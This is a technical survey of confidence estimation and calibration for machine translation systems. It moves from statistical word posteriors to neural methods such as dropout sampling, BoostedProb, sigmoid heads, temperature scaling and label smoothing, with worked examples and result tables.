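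A wider study by de Gispert, Blackwood and colleagues (2013), *N-gram posterior probability confidence measures for statistical machine translation*, covered translation into English from Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish, and from English into Spanish. Using the full word graph improved the estimates more than lengthening the N-best list. The researchers also combined word graphs from translating the same text from different source languages, which made the posteriors more reliable because a word that is ambiguous in one language may be clear in another. As with word labels, more of the high-confidence n-grams counted as correct when several references were available.

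## Alternative wordings and uncertainty in neural systems

Word posteriors worked for SMT because the search had already scored a huge number of alternative translations. Neural search usually keeps only a handful of candidates, so researchers have tested the stability of neural translations by sampling several translations at random, running the network repeatedly with small random changes, averaging several networks, or measuring how widely the probability spreads at each word. Like word posteriors, all these signals have the weakness that a sentence with several correct translations looks uncertain.

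### Why neural systems have no exact word graph

A word graph is compact because many hypotheses share its edges. In a phrase-based system that translates phrases in source order and whose language model uses the previous two words as context, any continuation adds the same score to two partial hypotheses if they cover the same part of the source and end in the same two words. The search can therefore merge them without losing anything, and the forward–backward algorithm can give each later edge a single score, whatever path leads to it.

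A neural system computes each token's probability from the whole translation so far, so two different beginnings never lead to exactly the same state. In *Exploring Recombination for Efficient Decoding of Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) show three partial translations of a Chinese sentence, which begin "according to some sources, the workers", "according to some sources, workers" and "it has been reported that the workers". All three continue with "of these two cities have already set up", but the probability of "already" is 0.72 in the first, 0.78 in the second and 0.66 in the third. A graph with one edge for "already" would have the wrong score for at least two of them.

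A system can still merge such hypotheses as an approximation, since the probabilities are similar. Zhang and colleagues merged two partial translations if their last four words matched and their lengths differed by at most one word. With a beam of 10, the resulting graphs contained about 2,000 translations on average. *Efficient Sequence Training of Attention Models using Approximative Recombination* (2021) describes a search that comes closer to the SMT sum. When several hypotheses end in the same k words, it keeps the most probable one and adds the others' probabilities to it. This is exact only for a model that uses no more than the last k words.

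Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021), in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, built graphs with thousands of outputs. They point out that two partial outputs should in theory be merged only if every possible continuation is equally probable after both, but checking this even approximately would take too much computation. In their graphs, several beginnings can lead to the same word, but the network computes the next probabilities from only one of them, so adding up the paths would mix probabilities from different contexts. Zhang and colleagues wanted a faster search, and Xu and colleagues wanted a wider choice of outputs, so neither group tested such sums as confidence scores.

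Without merging, the alternatives come from the beam, which is a small and biased selection. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the five hypotheses from an English–French system's beam search together held 14.6% of the probability on average, and that widening the beam to 200 raised this only to 22.4%. The hypotheses were also similar to one another. They collected ten new human translations for each of 500 sentences and matched each hypothesis to the most similar one. The five hypotheses matched only 1.9 different translations on average.

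A word's posterior would be misleading if it were computed from a list of five hypotheses that together hold only 15% of the probability. A word that appears in all five would have a posterior of 1, although most of the remaining 85% might belong to translations without it. Ueffing and Ney, by comparison, used lists of 10,000 or more hypotheses.

### Sampling and entropy

A neural system can also translate by drawing each token at random according to its probability. Each complete translation appears in proportion to its probability, so the researcher needs no weights or global exponent. If 21 of 30 samples contain "can", the word's estimated posterior is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.08. This is the SMT count rule applied to random samples instead of an N-best list. Ott and colleagues found that even 10,000 samples covered only 24.9% of the probability, but this estimate does not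 need high coverage, just as an opinion poll does not need to reach most voters.

Another experiment by Ott and colleagues shows why samples are better than a beam list for this purpose. They chose ten words in the training data and replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes, in a fixed ratio. When they sampled from a system trained on this data, the two substitutes appeared in nearly the same ratio, but beam search used the more common one too often. Posteriors from a beam list would therefore overstate the confidence in a wording to which the system gives only a slightly higher probability.

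Samples also give an estimate of the entropy over whole translations, known as Monte Carlo sequence entropy:

H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log P(yₙ | x)

Here y₁ to y_N are the sampled translations of the source sentence x. The measure gives only one value per source sentence, so it cannot distinguish a good translation of that sentence from a bad one.

Token entropy is cheaper, since it needs only the probabilities that the network computes anyway. For a translation of T tokens, the average is

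−(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at step t. It takes account of the alternatives at every step, but only those that could follow the words already written. A translation with a different word order contributes nothing beyond the point where it diverges.

### Dropout and ensembles

The SMT posteriors were computed from one fixed set of parameters. These parameters are estimates from limited data, and training the system again from a different random start would produce different ones. If a translation is probable under one set of parameters and improbable under another equally good set, its high probability under the first is partly due to chance. Researchers call this uncertainty about the parameters epistemic, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data.

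Dropout offers a cheap way to vary the parameters. It is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. Developers normally turn it off when the system translates. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, left it on, with 30% of the units off at a time, and ran the network 30 times for each sentence. They computed three main signals:

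- The average score is the mean, over the 30 passes, of the average log probability per token. The translation stays the same and the network only scores it again.
- The variance shows how much that score changes from pass to pass.
- For the agreement signal, the network writes a new translation in each pass, and a program averages the similarity of all pairs.

Suppose two translations both have an average log probability of −0.3 when the system runs without dropout. In three passes with dropout, the first scores −0.30, −0.35 and −0.40, and the second −0.5, −0.8 and −1.1. Their averages are −0.35 and −0.8, so the second translation's score depends much more on the exact parameters.

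Fomicheva and colleagues trained systems for six language pairs, on between 564,000 and 23.7 million sentence pairs each, and used them to translate sentences from Wikipedia. Each language pair had 1,000 test sentences, and professional translators gave each translation six grades from 0 to 100. The table shows the correlation of each signal with the average grade. The signs for entropy and variance are reversed, so higher is better throughout.

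| Signal | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, normal system | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Token entropy, normal system | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Log probability, dropout average | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Variance under dropout | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
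| Agreement under dropout | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Best supervised model tested | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Averaging over dropout passes improved on the normal log probability for all six language pairs, and agreement did so for five. Entropy helped only for Sinhala and Nepali. The best dropout signal outperformed the supervised model for those two languages, was about level with it for Estonian, and was behind it for the other three. The supervised model was trained on 7,000 graded translations per language pair, while the dropout signals needed no grades. Stronger supervised models have appeared since 2020, so this comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

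All the signals did badly for English to German. Most of those translations were good, with half of the grades between 81 and 93, which left little variation to predict. For Romanian, the middle half of the grades ran from 50 to 92.

An Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika shows how the agreement signal works. The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout, one version mentioned a silver bullet with a candle, and another read "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." Another sentence, about a split between internal and external viewpoints, was translated well, and its translation hardly changed with dropout, except that "gap" sometimes replaced "split".

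The agreement signal is the closest of these to the older word posterior, since both are high when alternative translations resemble one another. But it compares whole sentences instead of single words, and its alternatives come from changing the network rather than from the probabilities of one fixed system. Fomicheva and colleagues note that it also reflects how many valid translations the source has, so it does not isolate uncertainty about the model's parameters.

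Unlike the SMT posteriors, the dropout average measures whether one translation stays probable as the model's parameters change. It ignores alternative translations. A small experiment on Estonian suggests that the measure can reveal unfamiliar material. The experiment compared ordinary test sentences with the 500 Wikipedia sentences least like the training data. The normal log probability was almost the same for both, at −0.440 and −0.445, but the dropout average fell from −0.592 for the ordinary sentences to −0.685 for the Wikipedia sentences.

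However, the gain may not come entirely from measuring uncertainty about the parameters. The variance is the most direct measure of that uncertainty, but it did worse than the ordinary log probability for every language pair. The dropout average still contains the ordinary probability, and averaging 30 noisy estimates may make that probability more accurate.

An ensemble varies the parameters more thoroughly by training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions. Fomicheva and colleagues tested an ensemble of four networks on 400 Estonian sentences. Its probabilities correlated with human grades at 0.538, compared with 0.482 for a single network and 0.526 for a single network averaged over dropout passes. With so few sentences, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the order of the three is uncertain. The ensemble also translated slightly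 better, with an average grade of 61.2 against 58.9, but it requires training four networks, while dropout needs only one. The researchers found that using more than ten dropout passes added very little.

In the same test, they sampled a single translation per sentence and scored it by its own probability. The correlation rose to 0.533, but the average grade fell to 42.0. A better correlation therefore doesn't mean a better system. Poor translations may be easier to rank because their quality varies more. With longer training, another Estonian system's translation quality levelled off, but the correlation between probability and quality got worse.

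An average over the sentence can also hide its worst words. Two Estonian translations had almost the same average log probability, −0.50 and −0.48, but human grades of 62 and 1. In the translation graded 1, very probable function words offset improbable content words. The standard deviation of the token log probabilities captures this variation, and for English to German it had a correlation of 0.264, slightly better than the dropout average.

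### When several words are right

Neither dropout nor an ensemble solves the problem of several right answers. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, explain it with the German sentence *Ich werde anfangen*, which can become "I will begin" or "I will start". Suppose each version appears in half of the training examples. In each example, training rewards the system only for the word in that particular reference, so the average loss for the last word is

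L = −½ ln p(begin) − ½ ln p(start)

Suppose "begin" and "start" are both correct in a translation, and human translators use them equally often. If the system gives "begin" a probability of 0.99 and "start" 0.01, the average loss is 2.31. If it gives each 0.5, the average loss is 0.69, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the system towards an even split, which makes either choice look doubtful. The probability of 0.5 accurately predicts how often a human translator would use each word, but it is half of what it should be as a confidence score, because both words are correct.

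The more correct words there are to choose from, the lower their average probability must be once they share a total of at most 1. If k words are correct, at least one of them gets a probability of no more than 1/k. Word probabilities multiply over a sentence, so five independent choices between two equally good words produce 32 good translations with an average probability of at most 1/32, or about 0.03.

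Dinh and Niehues give examples from Tower, a large language model specialised for translation. Tower translated a German headline as "Brief note on the press – Friday", which human judges scored at 0.98 out of 1, but it assigned the whole translation a probability of 0.02. For the first word, it assigned 0.40 to "Short", 0.34 to "A", 0.19 to "Brief" and 0.04 to "Quick", all of which could begin a good translation.

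Entropy has the same defect, because it also rises when the probability is split between correct translations, such as the two for *Ces mots sont presque synonymes*. Sampled translations that use different synonyms also appear to disagree. Averaging more networks does not help, because they have all learned from the same ambiguous examples and tend to split the probability in the same way.

A sentence can have several correct translations, a source of uncertainty that Ott and colleagues call intrinsic. The translations may use different synonyms, or they may differ in details that the source leaves open. For instance, a translator working from English into a language that marks gender on more words may have to choose a gender that the English sentence does not specify.

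Extrinsic uncertainty, by contrast, comes from faulty training data. In two standard collections, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were largely copies of the source sentence. The English–French system gave the first word of a copy a low probability, roughly matching the share of copies in the data. After about three copied words, however, it continued copying with near certainty. A wide beam is more likely to keep the improbable first word and so to find the copy. In an experiment with English–German data, BLEU with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points when 1% of the training translations were copies.

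Outputs that copy the source sentence instead of translating it are a serious problem for confidence estimation, because nearly all their tokens have a high probability. Ott and colleagues found samples that repeated an English sentence almost word for word and had an extremely high probability as French translations. The useful remedies for copying do not rely on the confidence score. Removing poor sentence pairs from the training data and rejecting outputs that share at least half their words with the source raised BLEU by 0.5 points.

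The system also spread its probability more widely than the variation among human translations justified. Ott and colleagues used BLEU to measure how similar independent translations of the same sentence were. For English to French, two human translations had an average score of 44.5, while two samples from the system had 28.6. For English to German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2. Some of the excess probability went to near variants. Systems trained on data with a small share of exact copies of the source sentence produced too few exact copies, but about the right number of copies when the researchers also counted partial ones, which had never appeared in the training data.

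A good translation can have a low probability because the model also assigns probability to other good translations and to variants that nobody would write. A method that treats all these alternatives as correct accounts for the other good translations, but it may also reward the model for assigning probability to the variants nobody would write.

### Adding up the probabilities of rival words

Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, propose a simple correction called BoostedProb. At each step, a program looks for a group of dominant tokens, meaning those with clearly more probability than the rest:

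1. It sorts the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token.
2. It marks every place where the probability drops by more than 30% of its value and by more than 0.005.
3. It cuts the list at the last such drop and treats all tokens above the cut as dominant.
4. If the system chose a dominant token, its score is the total probability of the group. Otherwise the score is the token's own probability.

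The sentence score is the average of the token scores. In the headline example, the scores drop sharply after "Brief", from 0.19 to 0.04, so the group contains at least "Short", "A" and "Brief". The score for "Brief" therefore rises from 0.19 to at least 0.93.

The method depends on the dominant tokens being correct. Two Vietnamese speakers with a good command of English checked these tokens in 50 samples of Vietnamese speech translated into English, and accepted 89% of them. That figure includes the most probable token at each step, so the other dominant tokens may have been correct less often.

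For text translation, Dinh and Niehues compared the scores with those of XCOMET, which had access to reference translations. The table gives the correlations for sentences from the 2022 WMT competition.

| System and direction | Probability | Token entropy | BoostedProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German | 0.141 | 0.480 | 0.525 |
| NLLB, Chinese–English | 0.182 | 0.211 | 0.289 |
| Tower, English–German | 0.158 | 0.399 | 0.414 |
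| Tower, Chinese–English | 0.005 | 0.232 | 0.240 |

Boosting was much better than the plain probability, but for Tower it was hardly better than entropy. Entropy does not depend on which token the system chose, so boosting should have a clearer advantage over entropy for individual words. In a test with human word labels, entropy's correlations were indeed negative. However, Sarti and colleagues had found entropy at least as good as token probability for finding wrong words, so the negative correlations may be specific to this test. Boosting raised the correlation of the translating system's own probability from 0.176 to 0.232 for English to Chinese, but only from 0.143 to 0.146 for English to German.

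Speech transcription helps test the explanation because a recording normally has only one correct transcript. If boosting works by correcting for multiple right answers, it should make little difference in transcription. The correlation for English transcripts indeed rose only from 0.363 to 0.364, and the largest gain in four languages was 0.032.

Boosting resembles the SMT posterior in adding up probability over alternatives, but the two methods sum different alternatives. The SMT posterior sums the probabilities of translations that share a word, so probability given to a rival word lowers that word's score. Boosting adds the probabilities of the rival words together. In the earlier example of *Wir können das machen*, the hypotheses with "do" held 0.7 of the probability and the one with "make" held 0.3, which were the two words' posteriors under the count rule. A neural system with the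 same four hypotheses would give "do" a probability of 0.57 and "make" 0.43 after "we can". Both words are dominant, so boosting gives each a score of 1. This corrects the score for "do" but makes the wrong word "make" look just as safe.

The same happens with *vol* if a system gives "theft" 0.50 and "flight" 0.45, with every other word below 0.005. Both words get a boosted score of 0.95, although only one fits a passage about a plane. Boosting therefore gives too high a score when one of the competing words is wrong. The SMT posterior would at least have reflected the division among the system's hypotheses, but it is too low when the competing words are synonyms.

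Weak systems make the second kind of failure more likely. Dinh and Niehues tested speech translation models of several sizes and found that boosting lowered the correlation for very weak ones. The smallest model translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", its dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which are all natural English but unrelated to the source. Boosting added their probabilities and so increased the confidence in a hallucination.

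A more selective method would pool only words with the same meaning. Dinh and Niehues cite a 2024 method by Fadeeva and others that identifies which alternatives are synonyms of the chosen token and which contradict it, and computes the score from those two groups alone. The probability of "start" could then raise the score for "begin", while the probability of "flight" would still lower the score for "theft". This requires a reliable judgment of meaning at every step, whereas boosting needs only a sorted list.

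### A second output layer for confidence

In 2026, Dinh and Niehues tried to remove the competition between correct words instead of correcting for it afterwards. They left the translation system unchanged and added a second output layer, the sigmoid head, which reads the same internal state. For each token v, it computes a number z(v) and turns it into a score on its own:

s(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(v)))

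Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to add up to 1, so "begin" and "start" can both score close to 1. The system still chooses its words with the softmax, and the new layer only rates them.

Changing the function is not enough. If training labels the reference word as right and every other word as wrong, "begin" is right in half the examples and wrong in the other half, and its score still settles at 0.5. Dinh and Niehues therefore train the new layer on the reference token and ten sampled wrong tokens, and never sample from the dominant ones. With y* as the reference token and N as the set of sampled tokens, the loss at each step is

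L = −log s(y*) − Σ_{v in N} log(1 − s(v))

A training step does not push the score for "start" up or down when the reference has "begin", but raises it when the reference has "start". Leaving out the dominant tokens helped one of the two smaller systems used to compare training methods much more than the other. With wrong tokens sampled by their frequency, it raised the correlation with XCOMET on English–German translations from 0.209 to 0.508 for one system and from 0.521 to 0.588 for the other.

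The table compares the methods for Tower, with CometKiwi as the supervised alternative. In the first row, Tower rated its own translations. In the other two rows, it rated other systems' translations by computing scores for their words.

| Translations and target scores | Softmax | BoostedProb | Sigmoid head | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 English–German, Tower's own, XCOMET scores | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
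| WMT24 English–German, other systems', human scores | 0.094 | 0.215 | 0.272 | 0.349 |
| Biomedical texts, other systems', human scores, average of seven language pairs | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

The first row should be read with caution because its target scores come from another automatic metric, XCOMET. It belongs to the same family of models as CometKiwi, so the two may share errors, which would inflate CometKiwi's correlation. The methods rank in the same order in the second row, which uses human scores, but all the correlations are lower. CometKiwi had an advantage there too, since its training data came from earlier WMT competitions. On biomedical texts, CometKiwi did worse than both methods that use Tower's own output.

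The sigmoid head's advantage over boosting is less consistent than its advantage over the softmax. On Tower's own translations, it did better than boosting for seven of nine target languages and worse for Spanish and Korean. On the biomedical texts, the average difference was only 0.011. Boosting needs no training, so the extra layer may not be worth the effort for every system.

The low softmax figures also exaggerate the problem of competing words. Dinh and Niehues multiplied the token scores to get a sentence score, and their examples indicate that they did the same with the softmax probabilities. Multiplication lowers sigmoid scores near 1 much less. Dinh and Niehues did not test the average log probability per token, which would have been a fairer baseline for long sentences.

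Monte Carlo sequence entropy with ten samples had a correlation of only 0.093 on Tower's English–German translations. Replacing the softmax probabilities in that calculation with sigmoid scores raised the correlation to 0.441, but the sigmoid head alone still did slightly better with much less computation.

Like boosting, the sigmoid head also depends to some extent on the original system. If the softmax makes "theft" a dominant token in a passage about a plane, training never labels it as wrong there. The new layer can learn that "theft" is wrong there only from other passages where it is not dominant.

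## When a score can be read as a probability

A score can be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches a frequency. For a translated word, researchers have used three different frequencies: how often human translators chose the word in the training data, how often it equals the next word of a given reference, and how often it is a correct translation. This is one reason their results seem to conflict.

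Two made-up cases show how far these frequencies can differ. In the earlier example of *Ich werde anfangen*, "begin" and "start" are equally common after "I will". Suppose also that 2% of the target sentences in the training data are untranslated copies of the source, as in the data Ott and colleagues examined, while the test references contain none.

| Next word | Probability | Share of training translations | Share of test references | Share of cases where it is correct |
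|---|---|---|---|---|
| "begin" | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| First word of a copied source | 0.02 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Both probabilities match the training data exactly, and the one for "begin" also matches the references, but neither shows how often the word is correct. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) point out in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* that the usual training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data.

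Some researchers also use "calibration" for something closer to ranking. Wu and colleagues, for example, use it for the correlation between a translation's probability and its quality. A probability that was always a tenth of the quality score would correlate perfectly with it and still be much too low.

### The arbitrary scale of statistical scores

To fix the arbitrary scale of SMT scores, Ueffing and Ney raised every sentence score to a tuned power Λ, the global exponent mentioned earlier. With it, the fixed-position posterior of a word e in position i becomes

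pᵢ(e | f) = Σ_{h has e in position i} p(h, f)^Λ / Σ_h p(h, f)^Λ

In the example *Wir können das machen*, the four hypotheses had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising these to the power of 2 gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The two hypotheses with "can" in second position account for 0.25 of that 0.30, so the posterior of "can" rises from 0.70 to 0.83. The table shows the effect of other powers.

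| Power | we | can | do | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

With a power of 0, every hypothesis counts equally, and a word's posterior is the share of hypotheses that contain it. As the power grows, the top hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and the posterior of every word in it approaches 1.

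Ueffing and Ney tuned both the power and the tagging threshold to reduce tagging errors. This does not make the posteriors calibrated, because different combinations of power and threshold can produce the same tags. In the example, only "do" is flagged with a power of 1 and a threshold of 0.65, or with a power of 2 and a threshold of 0.75, although the posterior of "can" differs between the two. They reported the confidence error rate (CER) and AUROC, neither of which measures calibration.

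### Temperature scaling

The equivalent correction for neural networks is temperature scaling. It divides the network's numbers z(v) by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

P_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

This gives the same result as raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total, so a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a power of 2. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. A temperature of 1.13, for example, turns probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.76, 0.17 and 0.07.

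*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that recent networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling was often the simplest and most effective remedy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of held-out data. The method differs from Ueffing and Ney's mainly in this aim, because likelihood depends on the size of every probability, whereas the CER depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls.

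In classification, temperature scaling never changes the chosen answer, because the most probable class remains the most probable. In translation it can, because beam search multiplies probabilities from several steps. Kumar and Sarawagi give an example in which the right translation is "That's awesome". A system gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4. It then gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". "It's ok" is chosen, with 0.364 against 0.360. If the probabilities for the first word were 0.7 and 0.3, "That's awesome" would be chosen, with 0.42 against 0.27, although "That's" is the more probable first word in both cases. Ueffing and Ney's power could not have this effect, because they applied it to complete hypotheses after the search.

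### Predicting the next word of a reference

In early tests of neural translation systems, researchers gave the network the source and the correct preceding words of a reference translation, and measured how often its most probable next token matched the actual one.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, calibrated an English–German Transformer in two ways. With ordinary training, the model was overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.056. Temperature scaling with T = 1.13 reduced the ECE to 0.018, and training with label smoothing instead reduced it to 0.019.

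In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing takes a small share α from the reference token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary of K tokens:

target(v) = (1 − α) · [v is the reference token] + α/K

With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the target probability is just over 0.9 for the reference token and 0.0000025 for every other token. A network that gives the reference token a probability of 0.999 now has a higher loss than one that gives it 0.9, so training discourages extreme confidence.

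Label smoothing improved calibration but worsened the fit to the data. Müller and colleagues cite earlier results in which it raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8 but also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a network predicts the reference words, from 4.67 to 4.92. In their own tests, the network trained without smoothing predicted the references better at every temperature they tried. A network can have a low ECE without matching the full distribution of human translations, because ECE compares only averages within bins.

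Kumar and Sarawagi tested six publicly available systems. Five were recurrent networks, an older design that reads and writes one token at a time, and the sixth was a Transformer trained with label smoothing. They used a weighted ECE, which covers the whole vocabulary at each step instead of only the most probable token. Five of the six systems were overconfident, and the English–Vietnamese system was the worst. In its highest bin, the average confidence was 0.98, but only 82% of the predictions matched the reference. The Transformer was slightly underconfident, as expected with label smoothing.

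They found two main causes. One was the end-of-sentence symbol, which was much worse calibrated than other frequent tokens. When one English–German system predicted the end of the sentence with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. The other was uncertain attention. In four of the five recurrent systems, the ECE was higher where attention was spread over many source words. The fifth, a German–English system, followed this pattern only among its most confident predictions. A network averages the source words according to their attention weights, so the later layers receive the average but no measure of how widely the weights were spread.

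Kumar and Sarawagi therefore let the temperature vary with the attention entropy and the token's probability. They also lowered the probability of stopping when the system had not yet covered much of the source. The table compares this method with using a single temperature.

| System | Original ECE | Single temperature | Varying temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, recurrent | 0.098 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
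| English–German, recurrent, 4 layers | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| English–German, recurrent, 8 layers | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| German–English, recurrent, Google's design | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| German–English, recurrent, standard design | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| English–German, Transformer | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.017 |

A single temperature worked almost as well as the more complicated method for the recurrent systems, but it nearly doubled the error for the Transformer. Label smoothing is a likely reason. It lowers the likelihood of the references, so a temperature chosen to maximise likelihood tends to undo the smoothing. Müller and colleagues also found that changing the temperature of a smoothed network made its calibration worse.

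The varying temperature also improved translation slightly, by up to 0.4 BLEU points, and reduced the harm from wide beams. When Kumar and Sarawagi widened the Transformer's beam from 4 to 12, its BLEU score fell by 1.2 points without the correction and by 0.4 with it. They attribute the drop to wider beams letting in more partial translations with inflated scores, which can push out the best one.

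### Scoring the system's own words

A translation system in use predicts each word from the words it has already produced, which may be wrong. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) measured how this affects calibration in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*. They trained Transformers with label smoothing for English to Japanese, English to German and Chinese to English, on between 1.9 and 20.6 million sentence pairs. They labelled the words of each complete translation as correct or incorrect using translation error rate (TER), which is similar to WER but also allows runs of words to move. For English to German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.014 when the network continued from the reference and 0.158 when it continued from its own output.

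Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure bias, meaning that the network continues only from correct words during training and so never learns how reliable it is after a mistake. But the meaning of "correct" also changed between the two measurements. Suppose the reference is "the board holds a session downtown tomorrow" and the system writes "the board will meet in town tomorrow". In the first test, predicting "will" counts as one error, and the system then continues from the reference word "holds". In the second, "will meet in town" counts as four errors, although the words are correct and the last three may have high probabilities once "will" is in place. Part of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from comparing good translations with a single reference, and the experiment cannot separate this from exposure bias.

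The labels still contain some information about real errors. Tokens given too high a probability tended to be mistranslations or unnecessary additions, while those given too low a probability were more often linked to omissions. Rare words, pieces of words, and content words such as nouns and verbs were the worst calibrated. Underconfidence was more common in the first third of the sentence, perhaps because a sentence can begin in many ways and each choice narrows what can follow.

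Wang and colleagues also trained the English–German system with and without label smoothing and dropout, which here was active only during training.

| Training | BLEU | ECE on own output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.0 | 0.255 |
| Label smoothing | 24.5 | 0.150 |
| Dropout | 27.5 | 0.208 |
| Both | 27.7 | 0.143 |
| Dropout and graduated smoothing | 27.8 | 0.051 |

Dropout improved translation quality the most, and label smoothing improved calibration the most. Wang and colleagues' graduated smoothing uses α = 0.3 for tokens that an earlier network predicted with confidence above 0.7, no smoothing for those below 0.3, and α = 0.1 for the rest. It cut the ECE by almost two thirds, and the remaining errors were split about evenly between overconfidence and underconfidence. However, a system calibrated against TER labels also has lower confidence in valid rewordings, so its confidence may have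 become a less accurate guide to correctness.

Making the network larger raised BLEU but slightly worsened calibration, from an ECE of 0.143 to 0.150 for a deeper network and 0.161 for a wider one. Enlarging only the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, avoided most of the harm to calibration. The largest network had 264 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in current language models, so the result is a poor guide to them.

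### Large language models look underconfident

Marashian and colleagues used human labels to measure calibration on a system's own output, which avoids the problem of a single reference. They counted a token as correct unless annotators had marked it as part of an error. The ECE of token probability averaged 0.15 for Aya23 and 0.10 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They also plotted accuracy against confidence for Llama 3. Where its token probabilities were miscalibrated, they were too low, and so was the model's stated confidence.

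About 94% of Llama 3's tokens were correct, judging by how random labels performed. If nearly all the calibration error is underconfidence, an ECE of 0.10 implies an average probability of about 0.84. Aya23's translations into Japanese had the largest gap, with an ECE of 0.27, although annotators marked only about 1% to 2% of those tokens as errors. Annotators may have missed some errors, which would make the model look more underconfident than it was. But even if they missed as many as they marked, the ECE would fall by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

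A confidence score based on token entropy had a much lower ECE, 0.06 for Aya23 and 0.05 for Llama 3, but an uninformative score can have an ECE just as low. When 95% of tokens are correct, giving every token a confidence of 1 results in an ECE of 0.05. Marashian and colleagues rescaled entropy into a confidence, and the usual rescaling puts most tokens close to 1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is about 17 bits, so an even choice between two words, which has an entropy of one bit, still gets a confidence of 0.94.

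The systems of 2020 looked mostly overconfident and these language models look underconfident, but this does not show that newer systems assign lower probabilities, because the labels also changed. Matching against one reference counts valid alternatives as errors, which makes a system look overconfident. Human error labels accept these alternatives, so a system that splits its probability among them looks underconfident. Dinh and Niehues found evidence for this split within a single network, the speech model Whisper. Most of the tokens it chose had probabilities close to 1 when it transcribed speech, but the probabilities were spread much more widely when it translated speech.

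### What fine-tuning does to confidence

After training a language model on general text, developers usually train it further, which can change its probabilities. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that the calibration of several open models became considerably worse after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and responses. Label smoothing helped, but far less in some settings, a difference they link to the size of the model's internal states and vocabulary. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models became overconfident in every language tested, including languages probably absent from the tuning data.

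That test used multiple-choice questions with one right answer each, so the model's probability was not divided among several good answers. In translation, where several words can be correct, a shift towards higher probabilities could even bring them closer to the share of words that are correct, while making the remaining errors harder to notice.

Fine-tuning does not always cause overconfidence. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) trained models to predict people's next "like", and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.0056 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.0087 for one with 3 billion. The training examples recorded the same outcome that the test measured, so matching the data meant being correct. In translation the two can differ, because the training data contain only one of many valid wordings.

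*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, question answering and mathematics. It measured what it calls calibration with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is a measure of ranking. The ratio is based on how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident are discarded first. A value of 1 means a perfect order and 0 a random one. After fine-tuning, the ratio worsened in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and improved in the other 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the combinations that worsened and 47 of those that improved.

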